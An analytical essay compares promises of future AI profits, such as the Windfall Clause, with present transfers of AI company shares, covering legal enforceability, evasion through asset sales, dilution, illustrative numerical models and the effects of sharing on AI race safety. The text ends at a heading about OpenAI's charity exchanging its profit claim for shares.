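# Giving Away AI Equity Now or Promising Future AI Profits: Which Sharing Arrangements Last

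## What it means to share AI gains by promise or by transfer

AI companies may one day earn far more than any company has before. Proposals to share that money with people who don't own the companies take two basic forms. In a sharing promise, a developer commits now to hand over part of its future AI profits if they arrive. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes the best-known version, a contract covering profits so large that they make up a substantial part of world output, for example 1% or more. In a present transfer, the developer hands over shares, cash or other assets today, and the recipient owns them from then on. For example, the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, owns part of OpenAI's business.

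With either a promise or a transfer, years may pass between the signature and the profits, and the signer may not control advanced AI when the money comes in. A rival may buy the company, a government may seize it, or a firm that never signed anything may end up with the valuable system. Each of these is a control change, an event that puts different people in charge of the AI or of the firm that owns it. Control changes affect promises and transfers differently because of an old legal distinction.

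### Claims against a person, rights in a thing

A promise gives the recipient a claim against whoever made it, while a transfer makes the recipient an owner. Hansmann and Kraakman (2001) explain the difference in *Property, Contract, and Verifiability*. A contract right holds only against the person who granted it, while a property right also holds against anyone who later acquires the asset. A tenant's lease is property in this sense because anyone who buys the building from the landlord generally has to honour it.

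In their article, the closest parallel to a profit-sharing promise comes from the art market. A painter who sells a canvas can have the buyer agree to pay her a percentage of the price when he resells it, but that agreement doesn't bind any later owner. By 2001, several European countries had passed laws that require later owners to pay the royalty too, but California was the only US state that had done so.

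The rule exists because someone buying an asset cannot easily find out about every private bargain that earlier owners made about it. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that the law therefore enforces a right against later owners only where they have adequate notice of it, which in practice mostly limits such rights to a set of recognised forms. These include mortgages, copyrights, company shares and trusts, but not a bare promise of 10% of the profits from an AI system.

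A company is a legal person separate from its owners that can hold property, sign contracts and owe money. A share is a unit of ownership that usually carries a vote and a right to part of whatever the company pays out, though the Delaware Code's § 151, *Classes and series of stock*, allows shares with limited voting rights or none. Many large American companies, including OpenAI's business, have their legal home in the state of Delaware. A board of directors manages the company, and under the Delaware Code's § 141, *Board of directors*, holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove them.

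A charity is an organisation that must use its assets for a public purpose and has no owners who may take its profits. In a trust, a trustee holds the legal title to property and must manage it for someone else's benefit or, in some cases, for a stated purpose.

### One sale, two recipients

Two founders each own all the shares in identical AI companies, and each wants a charity to have a tenth of the gains. The first has her company sign a contract to pay the charity 10% of its future profits. The second gives the charity 10% of the shares. Before either company has earned much, each company sells all its assets (the models, the chips, the data) to a new firm for $1 billion. The second founder doesn't need her charity's agreement, because § 271 of the Delaware Code, *Sale, lease or exchange of assets*, lets a board sell everything the company owns if holders of a majority of the voting shares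 approve, and she still has 90%.

If the new firm pays in cash, the two charities do about equally well. Leaving aside tax and what the assets originally cost, the first receives $100 million if its contract counts the sale price as profit. The second receives $100 million as its tenth of what the old company pays out. Neither receives any of what the new firm earns afterwards. The second charity's shares give it no claim on those earnings because they are shares in the old company, which now holds cash instead of the AI.

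Now suppose the new firm pays in its own shares. It gives the old company a 20% stake in itself, also worth $1 billion at the time, and the old company passes the stake on to its shareholders. The second charity receives a tenth of that stake, or 2% of the new firm. Some years later, the new firm earns $1 trillion in one year, approaching 1% of world output, and pays all of it out. If the second charity still has its 2%, it collects $20 billion that year. The first charity got at most $100 million at the time of the sale. Its contract is still valid and entitles it to 10% of the old company's profits, but the old company no longer does any business.

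O'Keefe and colleagues considered this kind of escape and thought that a sale would usually leave the promise intact. The sale price counts towards the seller's profits, so the recipient still gets its share, and directors who sold assets for less than they were worth to the company would breach their duty to it. That seems right for a cash sale at a price that reflects what the AI will earn. The argument is much weaker when the price is low and the sellers have a reason to accept it.

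*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, describes such a case. A majority shareholder privately believes that one business unit has an 80% chance of soon producing a windfall. He presses the company to swap the unit for shares in a second company that never signed the promise. The existing shareholders receive those shares in proportion to their holdings. If the unit is valued too low, they lose less than they would in a cash sale because they now own part of the buyer, whereas the recipient of the promise owns none of it.

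The first charity could try to pursue the buyer. In American law, a firm that buys assets generally does not take on the seller's debts, but Business Law Today's *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability* lists four exceptions: the buyer agreed to take on the debts, the deal was a fraudulent attempt to escape them, the deal amounted to a merger under another name, or the buyer merely continues the seller's business. Texas has abolished the last two by statute, while most states, including New York, keep all four. Because a sale for shares leaves the old owners with a stake in the buyer, it looks more like a disguised merger than a cash sale does, which gives the charity a real argument in some states. The charity's position is worse in England if the buyer acted in good faith, because courts there will not force the seller to break its bargain with such a buyer, according to *The Windfall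 Clause has a remedies problem*. The charity may then have to settle for damages from the seller.

The effect of a sale on the promise therefore depends on how control changes hands. If the new firm had bought the first founder's shares instead of the company's assets, the contract would have stayed in force, because the company that signed it would still own the AI. Similarly, a founder who promises in her own name binds only herself, so the company owes the charity nothing.

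The promise does have one advantage over the shares if the old company dissolves after the sale. The Delaware Code requires a dissolving company to pay its creditors, and to provide for contract claims that depend on future events, before its shareholders receive anything. A charity with the contract would therefore be paid before the founder, rather than alongside her as a shareholder. But a company that is closing down has no future profits, so a claim to a tenth of them is worth nothing unless the contract set a sum for that event.

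Shares can also carry more protection than the second founder gave her charity. The founding document of Stream TV, a company in a Delaware court case, required a majority vote of one class of shareholders before any sale of substantially all of its assets or intellectual property. A charity holding such shares could have blocked the sale or bargained over its terms. The veto needs careful drafting, because if it dates from August 2023 or later, the Delaware Code lets a board hand over pledged assets without the shareholders' vote to settle a debt at least as large as the assets' value. The vote is still required if the founding document expressly covers that case.

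### Four threats

A sharing arrangement can fail through a sale of assets, but four other threats make useful tests because they affect different parts of an arrangement.

Dilution is the fall in a holder's percentage when a company issues new shares to others. A charity with 100 of a company's 1,000 shares owns 10%. If the company issues another 1,000 shares to investors, the charity owns 5%. Under the Delaware Code's § 161, *Issuance of additional stock* (2025), directors may issue new shares up to the number authorised in the company's founding document. Another section makes their judgment of what the company received in return conclusive unless there was actual fraud. Dilution need not immediately reduce the value of the charity's stake, since 5% of the company with the investors' cash can be worth as much as 10% without it. But the charity's share of the votes and of any later windfall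 shrinks. Issuing shares does not dilute a promise of 10% of the company's profits, because that percentage does not depend on how many shares exist. Borrowing can still reduce what the charity receives under such a promise, because interest payments reduce profits.

Insider capture means that a company's managers or directors come to steer the charity or trust that is supposed to oversee it. They might do so by choosing its board, or by being the only people who understand the business. Capture undermines both promises and transfers. A captured charity with a contract keeps its right to payment but does not sue when the company fails to pay. One with shares keeps its legal rights as a shareholder but votes as management would like, or sells its stake for too little.

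Nationalisation brings a company or its assets into state ownership. It is one form of expropriation, a state's taking of private property with or without compensation. O'Keefe and colleagues think that windfall profits combined with mass unemployment could create immense political pressure for nationalisation. If the state takes the shares, the charity that owned some of them has at best a claim to compensation, while a contract with the company may formally remain in force with the state as the company's new owner. If the state takes the models and data centres but not the company, both charities depend on whatever it pays the company for those assets.

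A collapse of existing property rights goes further than any of these. Courts and registries stop deciding who gets what, so neither a contract nor a title reliably brings in anything. A revolution could cause this, and so could a firm or government whose AI made it strong enough to disregard the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a firm owing money under the Windfall Clause would be one of the most powerful actors in the world and might use its position to undermine enforcement. One partial remedy they list is to give the recipients an ownership stake in the firm. That probably helps against a firm that fights its creditors in court. It seems less likely to help against one that ignores the court, since anyone who can disregard a contract can also disregard a list of shareholders. Money that a charity received and spent years earlier would not be affected by such a collapse,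 which is one reason to transfer cash.

### What a share rests on

Owning a share itself consists largely of commitments by other people. The company has to record the holder's name, directors have to pay her the same dividend per share as others in her class, and a court has to step in if they refuse. Under the Delaware Code (2024), the company's own stock ledger is the only evidence of which shareholders may vote at a meeting.

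Even being listed in a company's ledger may not make someone a shareholder. In *Pogue v. Hybrid*, a Delaware case, a company gave a man a certificate for one million shares when it hired him in 2011. In the years that followed, it paid him what it called dividends, and its ledger listed him as a shareholder. But he owned no shares, because the company's founding document authorised only 1,500 and its principal already held all of them, which made the certificate void. A charity that accepts AI shares without checking such formalities could unknowingly hold something weaker than a well-drafted promise.

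Legal theorists have long disagreed about how deeply contract and property differ. Wesley Hohfeld held in 1917 that owning land amounts to having a separate claim against each person who might walk onto it. On that view, ownership differs from contract only in the number of claims involved. In *The Property/Contract Interface*, Merrill and Smith (2001) object that property also differs in kind, because it binds people through their relation to a thing and not as particular individuals. But they find many cases in between, and treat both the number of people a right binds and how definitely it identifies them as matters of degree.

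They also argue that rights against the whole world only ever require others to keep away, not to act. That alone can benefit a landowner a good deal, but it benefits a shareholder much less, because a share pays only if directors declare a dividend or someone buys it. So the charity that owns 10% of an AI company has a strong right against a stranger who tries to take its shares, but a considerably weaker one against a board that prefers to keep the profits inside the company.

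## How a binding promise of future AI profits works and fails

The Windfall Clause relies on a difference between shares and contracts. A shareholder has to wait until directors declare a dividend, but a charity with a profit-sharing contract can demand its money as soon as the company's accounts show enough profit, and can sue if the company doesn't pay.

### From signature to payment

The AI company that makes the promise, the signatory, signs a contract with a separate organisation, the recipient, which collects the money and spends it or passes it on for the public's benefit. Every year the signatory calculates its profits before income tax as a percentage of world output, using its own accounts and an estimate of world output from a body such as the World Bank. It owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output. Above that, the rate rises in steps and, as with income tax, each rate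 applies only to the profits inside its bracket.

The table below applies O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative rates to a company whose profits equal 5% of world output. It uses a world output of $120 trillion, roughly the current level, so the company's profits are $6 trillion.

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Company's profits in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
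| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1.08 trillion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $4.8 trillion | $960 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company owes $970.8 billion for the year, about 16% of its profits. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06% of world output that year and would have owed nothing.

The 1% bracket raises little money, but it lets both sides practice making and receiving payments while the sums are small. A company that has already made several payments would also struggle to argue that it never meant the contract to be binding. The higher rates apply only to profits above each threshold, so the company always keeps part of any additional profit.

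O'Keefe and colleagues expect American courts to enforce the promise. They have traditionally favoured promises to charities, even when the charity gave nothing in return. California and New York also require that someone acted in reliance on the promise, but setting up an organisation to receive the money should satisfy this. A shareholder who sued to block the payments once the windfall arrived would probably fail, since Delaware judges are very reluctant to cancel an innocent third party's contract rights.

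### Cheap while a windfall looks unlikely

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if directors promise away a sixth of their company's profits, a court should judge them by the expected cost on the day they signed. Such a promise might seem to betray shareholders, and Delaware courts allow corporate gifts only if they are reasonable. As a guide, the courts have used the federal limit on tax-deductible gifts, which is 10% of a company's taxable income. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but in 2005 such a gain was improbable.

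"The Windfall Clause" estimates the expected cost for a hypothetical company that in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If that happened, the company would owe $488 billion a year forever. Taking 10% off those payments for each year of delay and multiplying by the 1% chance gives a cost today of $649 million. Dividing by 1.1 for each year instead, the usual method in finance, gives about $1.1 billion. In return, the company might get goodwill from customers, an easier time hiring researchers and a lower risk of nationalisation.

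This figure is small only because the windfall is improbable and decades away. If the same payments were five years away and as likely as not, the same method would put the cost at about $1.4 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much. The directors would then be less willing to sign and would lose their best legal argument for signing. O'Keefe and colleagues concluded in 2020 that "the clock is ticking".

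*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) offers some evidence against this. It models companies racing to build transformative AI and finds that they are often willing to join a wider range of windfall clauses after they learn how capable their rivals are. But the model assumes that every company's capabilities are public, and a leading developer usually knows more about its own prospects than anyone else does.

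The mining company Union Minière also offered to share a windfall it had already earned. It had made huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb, and in 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the profits. However, the company was offering a single sum of its own choosing, which is much easier to give up than a fixed percentage of every future year's profits.

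### Outspending the drafters

Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that anyone can write a windfall clause strong enough to bind a company once it has the profits. Leike wrote his critique two years before Cullen O'Keefe (2022) published it as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*. He imagines a company that makes $11 trillion a year and argues that it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for one year. The drafters must work before any of this money exists. Even if they had $10 million, which Leike considers an insanely high budget, the company could outspend them a million to one.

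He admits that the numbers are made up. Under the illustrative rates, a company with $11 trillion in profits would owe about $2 trillion, which lowers the ratio to about 200,000 to one, still far beyond anything the courts have dealt with. When American states sued the tobacco industry, their legal fees exceeded $8 billion, so at a million to one the tobacco companies would have had about $8,000 for their defense. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's allegedly spent several million dollars suing two activists, who represented themselves and spent about £30,000 over ten years, a ratio below a thousand to one. The activists lost, although the judge upheld some of their claims, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that they hadn't had a fair trial.

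Brad West, commenting on the critique, replied that once a company has hired excellent lawyers and gone through all the evidence, spending another trillion dollars changes little, because the result depends mostly on the judge and the facts. Richard Ngo pointed out that the beneficiaries would also have trillions at stake, and so a reason to spend heavily if they could raise the funds. O'Keefe replied that the contract should name one recipient or a few. Millions of separate claimants would struggle to organise a lawsuit, whereas a single recipient would collect the whole payment and so have a strong reason to sue. He would also make the company pay the legal fees of whoever enforces the clause, and would borrow standard terms from loan agreements, such as accounting duties and restrictions on where the company has its legal home.

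These are good answers when a company plainly owes the money and refuses to pay. A recipient with a strong claim to $970.8 billion could probably find investors to fund its case, especially if the company has to reimburse the fees. The answers are weaker when the company has rearranged its business so that it owes nothing. Extra money is then likely to help the company for longer, because it can keep paying advisers to try new structures until one works, and the drafters can't amend the text in response.

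### Profits that never reach the signatory

O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated the simpler ways a signatory might avoid paying. It might book its windfall in a subsidiary that never signed, but the clause can count consolidated profits, which combine the parent's profits with those of the companies it controls. The signatory also could not lawfully pay everything to its shareholders first, because dividends have to come out of a company's surplus, and that surplus should already account for a binding Windfall Clause payment.

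Breaking up the company would be harder to deal with. Suppose the company earning $6 trillion splits into five equal companies and gives the shares in all of them to its existing shareholders. Each new company earns $1.2 trillion, exactly 1% of world output, and owes $10.8 billion. Even if all five have signed the clause, together they owe $54 billion instead of $970.8 billion, although the same people still own everything. Consolidated accounts would not combine their profits because none of the five controls the others. The drafters would need a term that combines the profits after a split, and some way to make each new company accept it.

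A signatory can also lower its reported profits by raising its costs. It might spend nearly all its income on training larger models, reporting little profit for years while its shares rise in value. Or it might overpay for computing power from a firm that its own shareholders control. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing payments on the company's market value instead, because managers can't easily lower that without upsetting shareholders. But the company might then owe money in a year when it has made no profit.

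### What an English court could order

If a signatory sells its AI before the windfall arrives, the recipient's compensation depends on what a court believes about the future. In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, John Bridge, the law student whose example of a share swap appeared earlier, concludes that English courts are unlikely to award the recipient adequate damages.

Damages for breach of contract are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. But a court counts a loss only if the parties knew when they signed that it was a "not unlikely" result of a breach. Where the loss depends on something that might have happened, the judge estimates the chance, and awards nothing if it was only remote speculation. Suppose a company sells an AI system with a real 50% chance of producing windfall payments worth $1 trillion. The recipient of those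 payments has lost $500 billion in expectation, but gets nothing if the judge finds the chance fanciful. The recipient may struggle to prove that the chance was real because the best evidence is in the company's files.

Directors can justify the clause to shareholders by saying that a windfall is very unlikely, but the company's lawyers can later use the same statement to argue that the recipient's loss was too speculative to compensate. To prevent this, Bridge suggests a term in which both sides agree that a windfall is a realistic prospect. He thinks English courts would more likely than not treat the term as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. The term would also undercut the directors' claim that the promise cost almost nothing.

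Bridge infers that a rational company will often break the contract, because it then pays only if the recipient wins, and perhaps less than it promised. In the example, if the recipient had a 40% chance of winning the full $500 billion, breaking the contract would cost the company $200 billion on average, plus legal fees. Bridge leaves out the harm to the company's reputation and any wish among its staff to keep their word, both of which could matter a good deal.

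The problem is also much smaller if the windfall has arrived and the signatory still holds it, because the court is then dealing with an unpaid sum rather than a forecast, as Bridge accepts. If courts can still make such a company obey, the recipient should do fairly well. The promise is most vulnerable before the windfall arrives, when insiders can foresee it but judges can't.

English judges can also order a party to do what it promised, but they seldom do so when damages seem adequate, which may be the case for a promise of money, and they won't do it for a pure gift. They are more willing when the promise is for something unique, which can include company shares, so Bridge thinks drafters should seriously consider a promise to issue shares. For cases that end in damages, he suggests letting a panel of experts, chosen in advance, decide what the recipient has lost, though he expects companies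 to insist on including sceptics.

His other proposals concern good faith. American law implies a duty of good faith in contracts, which could cover evasions that nobody foresaw. English courts rarely imply one and have tended to read even an explicit duty narrowly. By the time Bridge wrote, some lower courts were reading such clauses more broadly, requiring each side to stay faithful to the agreement's common purpose. But the Court of Appeal had considered the matter only once in a decade, and it had confined the duty to two parts of the contract.

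Bridge would therefore open the contract with a long statement of its purpose, so that a company could hardly deny knowing what it had agreed to. He would add a general duty of good faith and separate, specific duties for foreseeable situations, such as telling the recipient about any planned sale or licence of AI systems. He also wants outright prohibitions that don't depend on good faith. For example, the company could not grant another firm rights in its technology in exchange for shares without giving a day's notice, so that the recipient could ask a court to stop the deal. The notice rule is probably his most useful suggestion, because a judge can establish whether the company gave notice without deciding what the AI was worth.

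Competition law is another problem. If many companies signed and publicised it, the UK authorities might treat this as an unlawful understanding between rivals, which would void all the agreements there. Bridge calls that interpretation a stretch, but still advises signatories not to advertise the promise or urge others to join. A company that followed his advice would lose much of the public goodwill that was supposed to make signing worthwhile.

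### What companies have offered instead

No major AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause by late 2026. AABoyles (2020) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether one would do so by 2025, in *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*. Forecasters put the chance at 1%, and the question resolved as "No". Companies passed up the promise when it was cheapest, which suggests that cost isn't the only thing putting them off.

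The closest recent arrangement is probably Anthropic's. In October 2026 the company committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline, apparently the $83 share price of its initial public offering that November. As with the Windfall Clause, more goes to the public as the company becomes more valuable. But the board is free to add nothing, and Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so no independent recipient could sue.

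Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company's stock-market filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting scholar interviewed in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026), similarly saw the fund itself as more an intention for the future than an act now.

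Critics and supporters of the Windfall Clause have also proposed changes to it. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, worries that managers would choose where the money goes, and proposes fixing the beneficiaries in advance. Larks also points out that the clause counts profits before tax, so the payment and the tax bill together could exceed everything the company earned. This danger is remote at the illustrative rates, since a company earning 5% of world output would have to face a corporate tax rate above 90%. Counting profits after tax would remove it.

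O'Keefe now thinks the best version would make the right to payment a tradable security. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the clause as a kind of treaty for sharing the prize among rivals.

Two promises that OpenAI made ended early. Not For Private Gain's *november update* records that OpenAI's charity once had a right to all profits above a cap. The charity has since exchanged that right for shares. For years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) found that this term appeared to end on 27 April 2026, before it had taken effect. Two parties to a contract can normally change it whenever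 they both agree, so nobody needed a loophole. A signatory and a recipient could drop a Windfall Clause in the same way, unless somebody else had the power to stop them.

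## A numerical comparison of promises and transfers

Promises and shares fail in different ways. A simple model with illustrative numbers helps show how likely each failure must be for one arrangement to beat the other.

### The basic model

Suppose that some company eventually earns a windfall, and call that company the winner. A recipient's expected share of the windfall is then:

- **Promise:** chance that the signatory wins × share promised × chance that it pays
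- **Stake:** chance that the company wins × share held × fraction left after dilution × chance that ownership still counts

| | Promise | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company wins | 40% | 40% |
| Share promised or held | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the company pays | 50% | n/a |
| Fraction left after dilution | n/a | 60% |
| Chance that ownership still counts | n/a | 70% |
| Expected share of the windfall | 2.0% | 1.68% |

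The promise is worth slightly more than the stake, but a small change in the estimates would reverse that. Dilution and the risk to ownership together leave the stake with 42% of its original value (60% × 70%), so the promise is better only if the chance of payment is above 42%. There is no track record to estimate that chance from. Someone who agrees with Leike that a company with trillions of dollars would outspend its creditors might put the chance at 10%, which would reduce the promise's value to 0.4%.

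Each of these figures should be for the case where the company wins, not an average over all outcomes. A winning company has more money to fight a contract and has probably issued many new shares to pay for computing power. Estimates based on ordinary companies would therefore probably make both arrangements look better than they are.

A collapse of the legal order would destroy both the promise and the stake. Suppose such a collapse accounts for the whole 30% chance that ownership stops counting. The promise's 50% is then a 70% chance that the legal order survives multiplied by a 71% chance that the company pays if it does. If the chance of survival falls to 35%, both values halve, to 1.0% for the promise and 0.84% for the stake, and the promise stays ahead by the same proportion. A recipient choosing between the two can therefore ignore the risk of a general collapse and compare the risk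 of evasion (the 71%) with the risk of dilution (the 60%). Nationalisation is different because a state might take the shares but leave the company's contracts in force.

### The same cost to the giver

A 10% stake is much more generous than a 10% promise because it also pays if the company does well without earning a windfall. A fairer comparison is between gifts that cost the giver the same amount.

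Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, of which $5 billion reflects the small chance of a windfall. Giving away 1% of its shares costs $1 billion. Promising 20% of the windfall also costs $1 billion, a fifth of that $5 billion. With the other figures unchanged, the promise is now worth 4.0% of the windfall, about 24 times as much as the stake's 0.168%. The chance that the promise is paid would have to fall to 2.1% for the two to be worth the same.

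This is a strong argument for promises, but only for someone who wants to share a windfall. The other 95% of the stake's value comes from futures in which the promise pays nothing. A charity that values a dollar equally in every future gains nothing by concentrating its claim on one of them, and it might even prefer to have the money in the others. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that if AI produces astronomical wealth, even a highly diluted claim could satisfy almost any material need, though not the wish to have more than other people.

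The promise's advantage also shrinks as a windfall becomes more likely. If windfall outcomes made up half of the company's value, 1% of the shares would cost as much as promising 2% of the windfall. The promise would then be worth 0.4%, still more than the stake's 0.168%. It would be worth less than the stake if the chance of payment dropped below 21%.

The calculation also assumes that the giver expects to pay. A company that privately expects to escape its promise half the time can promise twice as much at the same expected cost. A very large percentage may therefore be a sign of weak drafting as much as of generosity.

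### Several companies, and a winner nobody backed

The recipient in the basic model gets nothing in the 60% of cases where another company wins. Suppose company A has a 40% chance of winning, B 25% and C 15%. The remaining 20% is the chance that the recipient holds no stake in the winner, perhaps because it is a start-up that doesn't exist yet or a government project. If share prices are proportional to these chances, 10% of A costs the same as 5% of all three companies.

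Either holding has an expected share of 1.68%, but the recipient with shares only in A has a 28% chance of receiving anything, while the recipient with shares in all three has a 56% chance of receiving half as much. For a charity that mainly wants to have some resources after advanced AI arrives, holding shares in all three is better.

Promises such as Windfall Clauses from A, B and C would spread the risk in the same way, but all three companies would have to agree to sign. Shares are easier to collect. Bostrom suggests that charities buy them on the open market, and notes that investors can gain indirect exposure to private AI companies through listed companies that own part of them, such as SoftBank. A charity given A's shares can also sell some to buy B's and C's, if the terms of the gift allow it.

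None of this helps if the winner comes from outside the group. If the outsider's chance rises from 20% to 50% and the other chances shrink in proportion, the spread stake falls to 1.05% and equivalent promises from all three companies fall from 2.0% to 1.25%. Shares in suppliers would probably offset some of the loss, because even an outside winner is likely to buy chips and electricity.

### Which asset to give

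A donor could also give assets other than AI shares. The table below shows what $100 million in each of four assets might be worth later. It assumes that AI shares rise tenfold or lose 80%, that other shares double or lose 20%, and that the interest rate on ten-year bonds rises from 4% to 10% or falls to 2%.

| Asset | AI succeeds | AI disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $1,000 million | $20 million |
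| Broad share index | $520 million | $56 million |
| Ten-year government bonds | $63 million | $118 million |
| Cash | $100 million | $100 million |

The index does well if AI succeeds because it contains many AI shares. The calculation uses 40%, the rough proportion of the stock market tied to AI according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An index can also add an unexpected winner once that company lists its shares, but it misses any rise in the company's value before then.

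Bonds lose value if AI succeeds because rapid growth would probably push up interest rates. Companies would want to borrow more, and people who expected to be richer would have less reason to save. Existing bonds would keep paying their old, lower rate, so their price would fall. Their owner's share of a much larger economy would also shrink. Bonds are therefore a poor way to share in AI's gains, as is cash that the recipient doesn't invest.

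Cash gifts protect much better against the possibility that AI companies never earn much. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* points to a slump in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia, a sharp fall in SpaceX's shares soon after listing, and doubts about whether the leading AI labs will ever make lasting profits. Cash can also pay for something useful before anyone can take it. A donor who mainly wants the public to share a windfall should probably give AI shares or an index, and add cash for work needed now.

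### Whether sharing makes the race safer

All these figures leave out the possibility that the winner causes a disaster. If companies cut corners on safety to win, every arrangement is worth less, so the effect of sharing on the race matters a good deal.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of such a race. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

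When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.25, the leader accepts a 50% risk of disaster if the enmity is 0.5, but no risk if the enmity is halved to 0.25.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds to this model a pledge by the winner to give part of the prize to good causes. Losing is then less bad for companies that value those causes. Suppose that the winner pledges half the prize and that every company values a fully donated prize at 0.6. A safe win is then worth 0.8 to the winner and 0.55 to the loser, instead of 1 and 0.5. Because the gap between winning and losing is smaller, the leader raises its safety from 50% to 80%. Its expected payoff also rises, from 0.5 (a 50% chance of 1) to 0.64 (an 80% chance of 0.8).

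In the main example, two companies with an enmity of 0.5 sign a pledge before they know who is ahead. Without a pledge, the formulas imply an average disaster risk of about 23%. If the companies pledge the whole windfall, the risk disappears, and both gain on average as long as they value the donated prize at about 0.6 or more. If there were more competitors, or they were more closely matched, the companies would accept causes they like less.

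But the pledge takes effect only if every rival signs, and the model assumes that the winner keeps its word. In the example with a lead of 0.25, the winner would also need to pledge 62.5% of the prize to remove the risk completely. Under the Windfall Clause's illustrative rates, a company earning 5% of world output would pay about 16%, which would raise safety only from 50% to 56%.

The result also depends on what the losers think of the donations. If they consider them worthless, the pledge reduces the value of winning and losing in the same proportion, and safety doesn't change. Larks's objection about chief executives describes a worse case, in which safety falls. Suppose the winner's chief executive chooses the causes and values them as highly as cash, while the losers value them at only 0.2. If the winner pledges half the prize, winning is still worth 1 but losing falls from 0.5 to 0.35,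 and safety drops from 50% to 38%. Larks adds that the losers' executives would otherwise have gained a little from the winner's success through their own investments. Giving the money to an independent recipient whose purposes all the companies accept would largely answer this objection, but giving it to a fund the winner owns would not.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that a smaller prize can slow a race even if companies don't care where the money goes. In the model, three labs choose how fast to develop AI, and faster labs are more likely to win a commercial prize. Each lab also keeps some value no matter which lab wins. When the prize makes up half of the labs' total value, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When the prize makes up a quarter, the chance falls to 48.7%.

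The winner would have to give away two-thirds of the prize to produce that change. If every lab gave away the same percentage of its total value, the incentive to race would not change, because the prize would still make up half of what remained. A pledge with rising rates, like the Windfall Clause, is therefore the right kind for slowing a race, although the clause's illustrative rates are probably too low to slow it much. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking companies and find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, while restraint is the only one when the risk is high. Sharing therefore seems most likely to matter when the risk is between these levels.

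### Rivals that own each other's shares

Giving a charity 10% of every AI company would do little to slow a race unless the charity used its votes, because the other owners would still want their company to win. Cross-held shares, which rivals own in each other, change the companies' own incentives directly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists sharing windfalls between companies as one way to make a race less winner-takes-all.

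Suppose the two companies in the earlier example swapped 10% stakes, and the values in the model were amounts of money. Each company would keep 90% of its own value and receive 10% of the other's, so a safe win would be worth 0.95 to the winner and 0.55 to the loser, instead of 1 and 0.5. Safety would rise from 50% to about 59%. If the companies valued a fully donated prize at 0.6, as before, a pledge to charity would have to cover about 24% of the prize to have the same effect.

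Some evidence suggests that shared owners restrain competition in research. In *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, Taylor, Li and Liu (2023) found that venture capital firms with stakes in competing drug start-ups held back projects and funding at the ones that were behind. The effect was stronger where research cost more, as it does in AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, holding back the second-placed team would make the race safer by lengthening the leader's lead. But venture capitalists have far more influence over a start-up than a 10% shareholder has over a large AI company.

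Cross-holdings might even speed up research. *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* finds that cross-holdings reduce research spending when rivals learn little from each other's work, but increase it when rivals learn a lot. AI companies learn a good deal from each other's publications and products, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. Bostrom thinks owning shares in the leading American company might modestly reduce the urgency or scale of rival countries' own projects, but would not currently persuade those countries to stop.

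Cross-holdings could also cost the public money. *Free entry* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) finds that in most cases more overlapping ownership weakens competition, discourages new companies and leaves society worse off. If AI companies charged higher prices as a result, the public could lose more as customers than it gained from a charity's 10% stake.

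## How OpenAI's charity exchanged a claim on future profits for shares

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's charity gave up its right to the company's profits above a cap. In return, it received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant, which is a right to receive or buy more shares if stated conditions are met. This is probably the largest exchange so far of a promise to share future profits for an immediate transfer. Critics say the charity got far too little in return. Whether they are right depends mostly on contract terms that OpenAI has never published.

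### Profits above a cap

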